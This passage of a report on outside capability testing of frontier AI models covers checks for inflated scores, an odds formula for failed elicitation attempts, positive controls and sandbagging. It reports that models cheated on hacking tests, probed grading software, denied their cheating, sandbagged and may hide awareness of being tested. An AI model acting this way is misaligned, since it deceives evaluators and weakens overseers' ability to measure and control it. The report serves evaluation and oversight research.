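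Counting runs in which the model used a shortcut as failures is METR's standard method and the best choice for an outside attempt, because a team that wants to prove a higher score should not get credit for doubtful successes. The score may then be too low, since the model might have solved some of those tasks as intended if the shortcut had not existed. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the longest and most informative tasks. Where there is time, the team should close the loophole and run the task again, as Project Naptime's researchers did with the unintended solution in Meta's test.

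Cheating is common enough that every team should look for it. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it had checked attempted to cheat on its hacking tests. AISI uses "cheating" more broadly than "reward hacking", for any forbidden or out-of-scope action taken to reach the goal. The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems outside the test and probed the evaluation software for answers. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the rates over 475 runs per model:

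| Model | Runs with detected cheating (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8 |

AISI used another AI model to flag these runs and treats the rates as lower bounds, because the monitor may miss some. The rates count attempts, and most attempts don't change a score. AISI reads transcripts by hand before it publishes a result, and as far as it knows, no undetected cheating has inflated its published scores. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman counted successful cheating in older transcripts at the American institute. Models solved the task by cheating in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, but in at least 4.8% on an internal test of known security flaws, where they crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. How much cheating matters therefore depends heavily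 on how well the scorer is designed.

Reviewers have to check a model's actions for cheating, because asking the model is not reliable. AISI found that models often failed to admit what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. METR runs each task six times, uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, and has several people review those runs before it changes a score.

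If reviewers do this in the 40-task example and find that two of the eight newly solved tasks were reward hacks, the outsiders' score falls from 18 to 16. With six tasks newly solved and two newly missed, p rises to 0.29. The reviewers also have to read the developer's 12 successes, because removing false successes from only one side would make the comparison unfair.

A model that breaks into the grading software has shown some skill at hacking. The team should report that as a separate finding, because it doesn't prove that the model can solve the task it avoided.

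### Answers the model could look up

Contamination means the model already knew the answer or found it during the test. A model that memorised a solution in training can use it in the developer's harness too, so memory alone is less likely to explain a higher score for the same version in an outside harness. A better harness might still help the model recall the solution, for example by allowing more guesses. The larger risk is that an outside harness gives the model internet access. Models tested by the American institute looked up walkthroughs of hacking challenges and newer versions of the code they were supposed to fix. This risk grows with time, because people may have posted solutions since the developer ran its test.

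An outside team can accidentally leave answers where a model can find them. For *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) ran AI agents on hacking challenges at the research organisation RAND, and one model saved time and money by using progress that a different model had already made on the target. They present this as a warning about real systems that defenders have only partly repaired. In a test, part of the second model's score would come from the first model's work, so the team should reset every machine before each run.

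OpenAI recommends using private or newly written tasks and checking whether the model can reproduce details of a task before solving it. The outsiders can also rerun both harnesses with the internet off. If the lead remains on new tasks without internet access, neither exposure to the tasks in training nor online answers can easily explain it.

### How much of the gain was money

The last check is whether the extra score came from a larger budget. An outside team can apply the method from *Beyond Success Rate* to its finished runs and count only the successes that came within the developer's budget.

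In the example, suppose the developer stopped each run at 2 million tokens, the outsiders stopped at 20 million, and four of the outsiders' six genuine new solves came after the 2-million mark. By 2 million tokens, the outsiders had solved the ten tasks that both sides solved plus two new ones, which equals the developer's score of 12. The larger budget therefore accounts for the whole gain. But a harness built for long runs may start slowly, so the team should also give the developer's harness 20 million tokens, if it can, before deciding that its own harness added nothing.

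The developer's transcripts can show how much the token limit mattered. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, one model hit its token limit on about 81% of its failed Cybench tasks, and another did so on 19%. The first model's failures are therefore weak evidence of what it could do with more tokens. The second usually failed for some other reason, so an outside team would probably gain more by improving its prompts and tools than by raising the limit.

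### A re-test that changed everything at once

RAND has published two studies that look like a dramatic case of a beaten score. The earlier one, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), reports a randomised trial run for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of the 157 participants could use AI tools. On the easiest attack, AI access raised novices' completion rate by 18 percentage points, but most of the estimates were not statistically significant, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without AI.

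Sperisen and colleagues then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, and it solved all of them. The total cost was under $20.

| | Earlier study | Re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Several from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
| Harness | Chatbots | Claude Code, which runs commands itself |
| Human role | Participants carried out the attacks, with up to eight hours | A person gave simple prompts and dealt with stuck processes |
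| Result | Almost no one completed the harder attacks | The agent solved each challenge in under an hour |

The model, the harness and the human role all changed, so the two studies can't show which made the difference. They don't show that Aguirre and colleagues under-elicited the 2025 models. The trial measured how much those models helped people, and the re-test measured what newer models could do almost alone. In the trial, refusals also slowed down half of the participants with AI access.

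The easiest way to separate the causes would be to run Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.1 on the same challenges. If the older model solved them, the harness and the human role would explain most of the change, and the ability would already have existed during the trial. If it failed, the newer models would explain more of the change. Testing a second group of novices who used Opus 4.6 as a chatbot would show how much the agent software mattered.

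The main finding about the present doesn't depend on the comparison. An agent that anyone could buy solved challenges that nearly all the participants had failed to solve. Sperisen and colleagues go slightly beyond their evidence when they say that people without any cyber expertise can now solve these challenges. They showed that prompts without expert knowledge worked, but they did not report a new trial with novices. They also warn that the targets were passive, so the result is little evidence of how the agent would do against defenders who notice and respond to an attack.

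### Where a real gain comes from

If a higher score passes all these checks, the outsiders must have spent more than the developer, used more skill or had a method that did not exist when the developer ran its test. Often more than one of these will be true. The three-setup design described earlier can separate the effect of spending from the other two. To tell skill from a later method, reviewers can compare the technique's first publication date with the date of the developer's test.

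Whether the developer was at fault is a separate question from whether the model is dangerous. OpenAI's playbook says that for claims about ability, "avoidable under-elicitation is a measurement failure", which is a useful standard for blame. By that standard, a developer is at fault for leaving out a debugger that every professional uses, but not for missing a technique invented a year later. Attackers can use both the debugger and the technique with a model that is still available.

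| Source of the gain | Is the developer at fault? | Does it matter for the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| More money | Yes, if the attackers it planned for could spend as much | Yes, if any realistic attacker could spend as much |
| More skill | Yes, if the technique was public or its own engineers used it elsewhere | Yes, if attackers have the skill or can copy the harness |
| A later method | No, if it reported its margin honestly | Yes, for as long as people can use the model |

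Money is the easiest of the three to judge. In the example, the four extra solves took ten times the developer's budget. If that was $100 per target instead of $10, most criminals could afford it, and a developer that planned for professional criminals should have tested at that level. If it was $1 million instead of $100,000, only a few groups could pay, and the developer's lower budget might have been reasonable.

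The skill needed to get a higher score is harder to judge because it may soon drop. A harness that took experts months to build can be copied in minutes once someone publishes it. It helps to compare the outside attempt with what the developer's own staff were already doing. If the company's engineers used compaction in its commercial products but its safety team tested without it, the company can hardly claim the technique was unknown.

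A developer can do everything right and still be wrong about what its model can do, because a new technique may later make the model succeed where it once failed, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out. Shah and colleagues warn that this may reveal, after release, that the safeguards were too weak. The developer isn't to blame for failing to foresee a particular technique, but it should have expected that new ones would appear. Once a method is public, a careful developer will also try it. Kang and colleagues' trick of rewriting pessimistic summaries was new in 2026, but a developer that tests its next model without trying it will have a weaker excuse for missing a capability.

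### What the developer should do next

Once a gain is verified, the developer should first re-test the model using the outsiders' harness on its own final tasks. This takes little work compared with building the harness, and it shows whether the gain carries over to the test that informed the release decision. The developer should focus on tests where the old score was close to the alarm level. It should also re-test its other models, since it probably got their low scores with the same weak harness. Irregular found that GPT-5.5 had already identified the most severe vulnerabilities that GPT-5.6 Sol found. A developer that restricted only the newer model after a result like that would leave the same ability available in the older one.

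If the new score is still below the alarm level, the developer should widen its safety margin. In the example, the genuine score rose from 12 tasks to 16, or from 30% to 40%, against an alarm level of 50%. A later model that scores 42% in the developer's old setup might reach 52% with the outsiders' harness and budget. The developer shouldn't add ten points to every score, because the gain could differ for another model and luck may have exaggerated the gain measured here. But until it adopts the better setup, it should test further when a model scores about 40%.

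If the new score reaches the alarm level, the developer should reconsider the release, whoever was at fault. If it runs the model on its own servers, it can add filters, monitor users more closely or limit the riskiest functions to vetted customers. If the model is open-weight, like gpt-oss, the developer can only warn defenders and hold back the next version, so it should account for the possibility of a better harness before release.

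The developer may not need to wait for statistical certainty before acting. A p-value of 0.11 is weak evidence that an outside team's harness is better, but the developer can rerun 40 tasks for a few hundred or a few thousand dollars. For a closed model near its alarm level, extra monitoring during the few days this takes would be a small burden compared with the potential harm if the outside team is right.

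## Judging a failure: how much reassurance does it give?

When an outside team can't beat a developer's score, the score may be about right, or the team may have lacked the time, access or skill to beat it. To interpret the failure, a reader has to know how likely the team was to get a higher score if one was possible.

### The odds after a failure

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a formula for this. Kaur's subject is red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave harmfully, but the formula works for any attempt to draw something out of a model. It needs two numbers:

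- **q1** is the chance that the team succeeds if the model has a hidden ability, meaning one that the developer's score missed.
- **q0** is the chance that the team appears to succeed when there is no hidden ability, because of luck, leaked answers or reward hacking that nobody noticed.

After n independent failures,

odds after = odds before × [(1 − q1) ÷ (1 − q0)]^n

The odds are the probability that the hidden ability exists divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 40% probability means odds of 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.67.

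In Kaur's example, q1 is 0.9 and q0 is 0.1, so each failure multiplies the odds by 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or one ninth. Kaur measures evidence in bits, each of which halves the odds, so one failure gives 3.17 bits. A fixed list of test prompts provides evidence much more slowly. If an unsafe model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000, and an acceptable model does so half as often, testers would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful answers to get as much evidence as one failure gives.

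A high q1 is worth little if q0 is also high. With q1 at 0.9 and q0 at 0.85, five failures in a row provide less evidence than one failure in the first example.

### A worked case

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 40% chance that a developer's score is too low by enough to matter, for example by hiding that the model has reached the alarm level. A strong outside team has a q1 of 0.7 and a weak one has a q1 of 0.2. Both check their successes carefully, so q0 is 0.05 for both. These numbers are invented to show how the formula behaves.

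| Result | Odds multiplied by | Chance that the score is too low |
|---|---|---|
| No attempt yet | – | 40% |
| Weak team fails | 0.84 | 36% |
| Strong team fails | 0.32 | 17% |
| Two strong teams fail independently | 0.10 | 6% |
| Two strong teams fail with the same methods | About 0.32 | About 17% |
| Strong team succeeds | 14 | 90% |

The weak team's failure hardly changes the odds, although a press release could describe it in the same words as the strong team's. A success multiplies the odds by q1 ÷ q0, which is a much larger change than a failure by the same team produces.

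When judging a failure, q1 matters much more than q0. If sloppy checking raised q0 to 0.2, a success by the strong team would leave the reader at 70% instead of 90%, but a failure would leave the reader at 20% instead of 17%. Kaur admits that q0 is hard to estimate and suggests using an upper limit, which makes a failure look slightly less reassuring than it is.

Whether 17% is low enough depends on how much worse it would be to wrongly treat a model as safe than to delay it unnecessarily. Under Kaur's decision rule, if the mistake would be L times as bad as the delay, the developer should go ahead only when the odds that the model has the ability are below 1 ÷ L. One failure by a strong team leaves odds of 0.21, which is low enough only if the mistake would be less than about five times as bad. If it would be 100 times as bad, the developer would need four independent failures by strong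 teams or 25 by weak ones. Developers can rarely arrange that many, so they would need other evidence that the ability is absent.

### How large a gain the team could have seen

To beat a score, a team has to build a better setup and then show in a test that it is better. In the example protocol, the model had to solve at least 12 more of the 80 tasks with the team's harness than with the developer's, a margin of 15 percentage points. If a better harness would raise the model's true score from 30% to 55%, the measured gain would still fall below 15 points by chance about one time in ten. If the team has a 78% chance of building that harness, q1 is 0.78 × 0.9, or about 0.7.

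Now suppose the better harness would raise the true score to only 45%. The measured gain would fall short of the margin about half the time, so q1 would be about 0.39, and a failure would leave a 30% chance that the score was too low. The team should therefore say in advance how large a gain its test could reliably detect. Kaur includes this figure in a template for reporting failures and says that evaluators must not choose it after seeing the results.

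### What counts as a separate failure

Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the formula by counting too many trials. An expert who sends a model 100 prompts, adjusting each one based on the last answer, has run one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and carrying nothing over.

For hidden abilities, even an attempt that starts from scratch may add little reassurance. A q1 of 0.7 could mean that the team has a 70% chance of finding any hidden ability, or that its methods always find 70% of the kinds of hidden ability a model might have and never the rest. In the second case, the team would learn nothing by repeating the whole attempt with new random seeds. Two real teams usually fall somewhere between these cases. If the second strong team had a 35% chance of finding what the first had missed, the two failures together would leave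 a 13% chance that the score was too low.

A sponsor who can pay for two attempts should choose teams with different tools and backgrounds, and at most one of them should start from the developer's harness.

Repeated runs within one attempt measure only how often the model could succeed in that harness. If it fails all n runs, the true success rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n) with 95% confidence, or roughly 3 ÷ n when n is large. ChatGPT agent's 16 failures on one simulated network ruled out only success rates above about 17%, so its later success in one of 30 tries did not contradict them.

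### Measuring q1 with a positive control

A team can estimate its own q1 with a positive control, a trial on a model known to have the ability. Kaur says that AI companies routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedure brings out the ability, and that nobody can weigh a failure without this figure. *Auditing Discovery Claims* (2026) proposes a way to check whether an AI agent has gained a new capability. The agent in the paper scored low, but the paper relies on a positive control, not the low score, to show that the audit can tell a real capability from a false one.

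The password-locked models that METR suggested, which hide an ability until given a password, can serve as controls. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* recommends repeating such trials with models that underperform in different ways. Researchers could also mix in models that really lack the ability, without telling the team which are which. Any apparent successes on those would give an estimate of q0.

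The main difficulty is that the control may be too easy. According to *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), prompting and further training easily bring out the abilities of password-locked models and models prompted to underperform. A team that succeeds on these models has shown that the ability was poorly hidden, and its estimated q1 will be too high. The researchers must also make sure that the model still has the ability, because training a model to hide an ability can destroy it.

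A few controls also can't give a precise estimate of q1. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports a blind exercise in which one team tried to identify which of ten models were deliberately underperforming. The paper says one team and ten models are too few to estimate a detection rate. If a team found the hidden ability in seven of ten control trials, the 95% interval for q1 would run from about 35% to 93%. In the worked case, the chance that the score was too low after that team's failure could then be anywhere from 5% to 31%. Ten full controls would also take ten times as much work as the attempt, so most teams would have to run shorter ones and accept a less reliable estimate.

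Redwood Research also points out that all these control models were built to underperform, so a model that holds back for its own reasons might respond differently. Using controls that underperform in different ways reduces this worry.

An organiser could instead use a model whose score outsiders have already raised. For example, they could give a team MiMo-V2.6-Pro in the original ExploitBench harness, where it scored 32.4%, and see how close the team came to the 67.0% that Kang and colleagues reached. This would test whether the team can find missing improvements to a harness, which is closer to the job it will have on a new model than unlocking a password is. But it works only with people who don't know the published solution. It would also make q1 look too high, because researchers know only about the gains that somebody managed to find.

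### What to publish with a failure

An estimate of q1 applies only to a team working under similar conditions. If a team did well on its controls with a month and a helpful-only model, but then had a week with a model that kept refusing, its failure deserves a much lower q1. Readers can make that adjustment only if the team publishes the conditions:

| What to publish | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
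| Effort: working days, tokens and tries per task, cost, and the last part of the success curve | If the score was still rising when the team stopped, a bigger budget might have beaten the developer's score |
| Access: model version, filters, refusals, reasoning traces, fine-tuning, and advice from the developer | A refusal can look like inability, and advice makes the attempt less independent of the developer's own |
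| Skill: the team's experience, its earlier results and its record on positive controls | These are the best evidence for q1 |

Kaur's template also includes q1, the control behind it, a value or upper limit for q0, and the factor by which the failure changes the odds. Current reporting is much less complete. In a preliminary look at nine public documents from AI companies, Kaur found only one result reported with both the exact number of harmful outputs and the exact number of trials.

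In the example protocol, a useful report of a failure might state that four people with 20 business days, the helpful-only model and $100 per target solved 29 of 80 tasks, compared with 24 in the developer's harness. It might add that the same team found the hidden ability in six of eight controls. A statement that outside experts were unable to improve on the developer's score could equally describe this work or an attempt by two people with a free account.

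Readers also need to know how many other teams tried. If five teams tried and the developer mentioned only the four that failed, its report would be misleading. A commitment to publish every result, like the one in the example protocol, prevents this if the developer makes it to every team.

### Attackers with more resources than the evaluators

Redwood Research distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. "Human-bounding" elicitation estimates the most a person could get a model to do, for example by building a harness or training the model further. "Generalization-bounding" elicitation estimates how dangerously the model itself might behave in real use, where something may bring out behaviour that the tests did not.

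Redwood Research thinks a failure is conceptually fairly simple to judge when the concern is human misuse. The outside team stands in for the attackers, so its failure is reassuring if it has more labour and skill than they do. A team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers all the lone terrorists who might misuse the model, and each contractor is probably more skilled.

Even when a small team's failure is good evidence about criminals, it may be almost no evidence about a government. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that evaluators can probably outdo amateurs but may not match a state with large resources and specialised experts. Such a state's full capabilities are also classified, so evaluators may not know what they have to match. If bringing out an ability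 takes a state's resources, a four-person team's q1 might be 0.1, and its failure would lower the 40% only to 39%.

Evaluators have some advantages, such as helpful-only models and permission to train the model further. But these depend on the developer keeping the model's weights secret, and Barnett and Thiergart cite experts who believe determined states could already steal the weights.

Barnett and Thiergart also give a reason to worry less about states. A state with skilled hackers may find it easier to use them than to spend months drawing out the abilities of a model that is no better than they are. This doesn't apply when a model can do something new or make an attack much cheaper. GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardened network at a median cost of $168, so the argument is no longer very reassuring for hacking.

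### Methods that come later

A failure is evidence only about the methods the team could have used at the time. Redwood Research doubts that a developer could assemble a team to stand in for the whole machine-learning research community, which keeps publishing better ways to train models and build harnesses. It recommends rerunning the tests as methods improve. Attackers and evaluators can read the same publications, so a team that was stronger than the attackers should stay stronger if it keeps up with the research.

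The reassurance fades faster when methods improve faster. Suppose the strong team's failure leaves a 17% chance that the score is too low, and there is a 20% chance that someone will publish a technique over the next year that would raise the score by the margin that matters. After that year, the chance that the old score understates what attackers can do is 0.17 + 0.83 × 0.20, or about 34%, which is almost back to the original 40%.

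The problem is worst for an open-weight model, because its developer can't add safeguards later. To be reassuring, a failed attempt before release then has to rule out success with any method that might appear while people are still using the model.

### When the model holds back

Redwood Research's comparison of labour and skill doesn't help with the second purpose, estimating how the model itself might behave, because a model that sandbags (deliberately does badly on tests) can hide its abilities from a team of any size. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* gives the example of a model with very dangerous hacking abilities that gets a "medium risk" rating by sandbagging.

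Models have already underperformed in tests designed to tempt them to do so. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 sometimes sandbagged to avoid losing abilities it needed for a long-term goal. Apollo's *Scheming research*, a list of its pre-release tests, also records evidence of sandbagging by a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Sandbagging is especially troublesome because it can make the developer and the outsiders fail for the same reason. In the worked case, suppose that 5 of the 40 percentage points come from the possibility that the model sandbags well enough to fool every team. One failure by a strong team then leaves a 21% chance that the score is too low, and two independent failures leave 12% instead of 6%. However many strong teams fail, the chance never drops below about 8%, because none of them could have exposed the sandbagging.

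A direct test for sandbagging could lower that limit. Apollo ran one on GPT-5.5, giving it a motive to hold back. OpenAI reports that the model answered every question correctly in two versions of the test and scored 99.6% in a third, where it had an incentive to score below 50%. It was the first OpenAI model Apollo had tested that did not sandbag on any of these tasks.

But the 52% of samples in which Apollo found signs of test awareness came from the third test, and in some the model identified it as a test of sandbagging or deception. Across all of Apollo's tests, the rate was 22.1%, up from 17.3% for an early version of GPT-5.4 and 11.7% for an early version of GPT-5.3 Codex.

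Perhaps GPT-5.5 does not hold back, or perhaps it recognised the test and gave the answers its testers wanted to see. The other 48% of samples, in which it showed no clear sign of awareness, lend some support to the first explanation. Nearly all the answers were correct, so the model must have answered correctly in most of those samples too. If it had been sandbagging only when it thought nobody was testing it, its score should have been much lower. This reasoning fails if the model can notice a test without writing that down.

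Results from later models make that possibility harder to dismiss. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did. It may have been worse at noticing tests, or it may have noticed them without saying so. Astra then mentioned being tested in 41.1% of Apollo's samples, against 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. Apollo had three days with Astra and saw little misbehaviour. OpenAI reports that Apollo did not consider this substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, given the short time and the model's awareness of being tested. Those tests were about deception and sabotage, but the same logic applies to a failed attempt to beat a score, because readers learn little when a test with a low q1 finds nothing.

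Apollo went further with Claude Opus 4.6 and declined to give any formal assessment. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* cites Anthropic's system card, which lists the model's strong awareness of being tested as one reason. If an outside team can't estimate q1 at all, declining is better than publishing a failure that might reassure readers.

Further training may bring out an ability that a model is hiding. Redwood Research expects training to remove sandbagging fairly easily if the model sandbags on the training tasks and the training penalises poor results, because "don't hold back" is simple to learn. But a model might sandbag only where it matters most. In one of Redwood Research's examples, a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains on five and tests on the other five. If the model holds back only on one of the test tasks, the training doesn't address the sandbagging. Barnett and Thiergart add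 that nobody can supply training examples for abilities beyond what humans can do, such as finding a new kind of security flaw.

Because these methods are imperfect, the size of the safety margin also matters. Apollo Research (2026) notes that the EU Code requires developers to use elicitation methods that minimise the risk of sandbagging and to leave safety margins for the limits of their tests. In the worked case, the margin would have to cover the 8% that remains however many attempts fail.

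### Does a failed attempt say more than a clean review?

One reply to all these doubts is that a serious attempt that fails still says more than a review of the developer's documents that finds nothing wrong. The formula can test this. For a review, q1 is the chance that the reviewers find a serious fault if the score is too low, and q0 is the chance that they report one when the score is about right. Reviewers will sometimes find a fault that looks serious but wouldn't have changed the result, so q0 is probably higher for a review than for a carefully checked attempt. With a q0 of 0.2 for reviews, the results might look like this:

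| Evidence | q1 | q0 | Chance that the score is too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean review of design documents only | 0.3 | 0.2 | 37% |
| Weak team fails | 0.2 | 0.05 | 36% |
| Clean review with transcripts | 0.5 | 0.2 | 29% |
| Strong team fails | 0.7 | 0.05 | 17% |
| Strong team fails and a review with transcripts is clean | – | – | 12% |

On these numbers, the reply is right about strong attempts. For a clean review to give as much reassurance as the strong team's failure, q1 would have to be about 0.75, meaning the reviewers would catch three-quarters of the cases in which the score was seriously too low. That seems unlikely, because reviewers can't tell from a record what an untried technique would have done.

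The reply is wrong about weak attempts, because the weak team's failure gives about as much reassurance as a review without transcripts, and less than a review with them. If outsiders can have only a week with the model, they would probably reassure the public more by using it to review the developer's failed runs. The last row assumes that the review and the attempt are independent, which is plausible because they tend to catch different faults.

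Nobody has measured a review's q1 in this way, but doing so would be easier than running controls on models. An organiser could plant known faults in an evaluation's records, such as a crashing tool or a prompt cut in half, and count how many the reviewers find. The two approaches can take similar amounts of labour. The outside review of DeepMind's scheming argument took about four person-months, and the example protocol uses four people for a month.

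If the worry is sandbagging, the developer's records may be more useful than another attempt. A model that hides its hacking ability in a test might use it when an employee asks for help with a difficult security problem, and the developer's monitoring logs could show this. In its June 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR counted OpenAI's extensive monitoring of internal use, and its willingness to share the incidents it found, as good signs. METR also wrote that it might become more worried if future models showed far fewer problems, because they might have learned to avoid detection. An outside team that sees only its own test runs can't tell whether a model has improved or has become better at hiding its problems.
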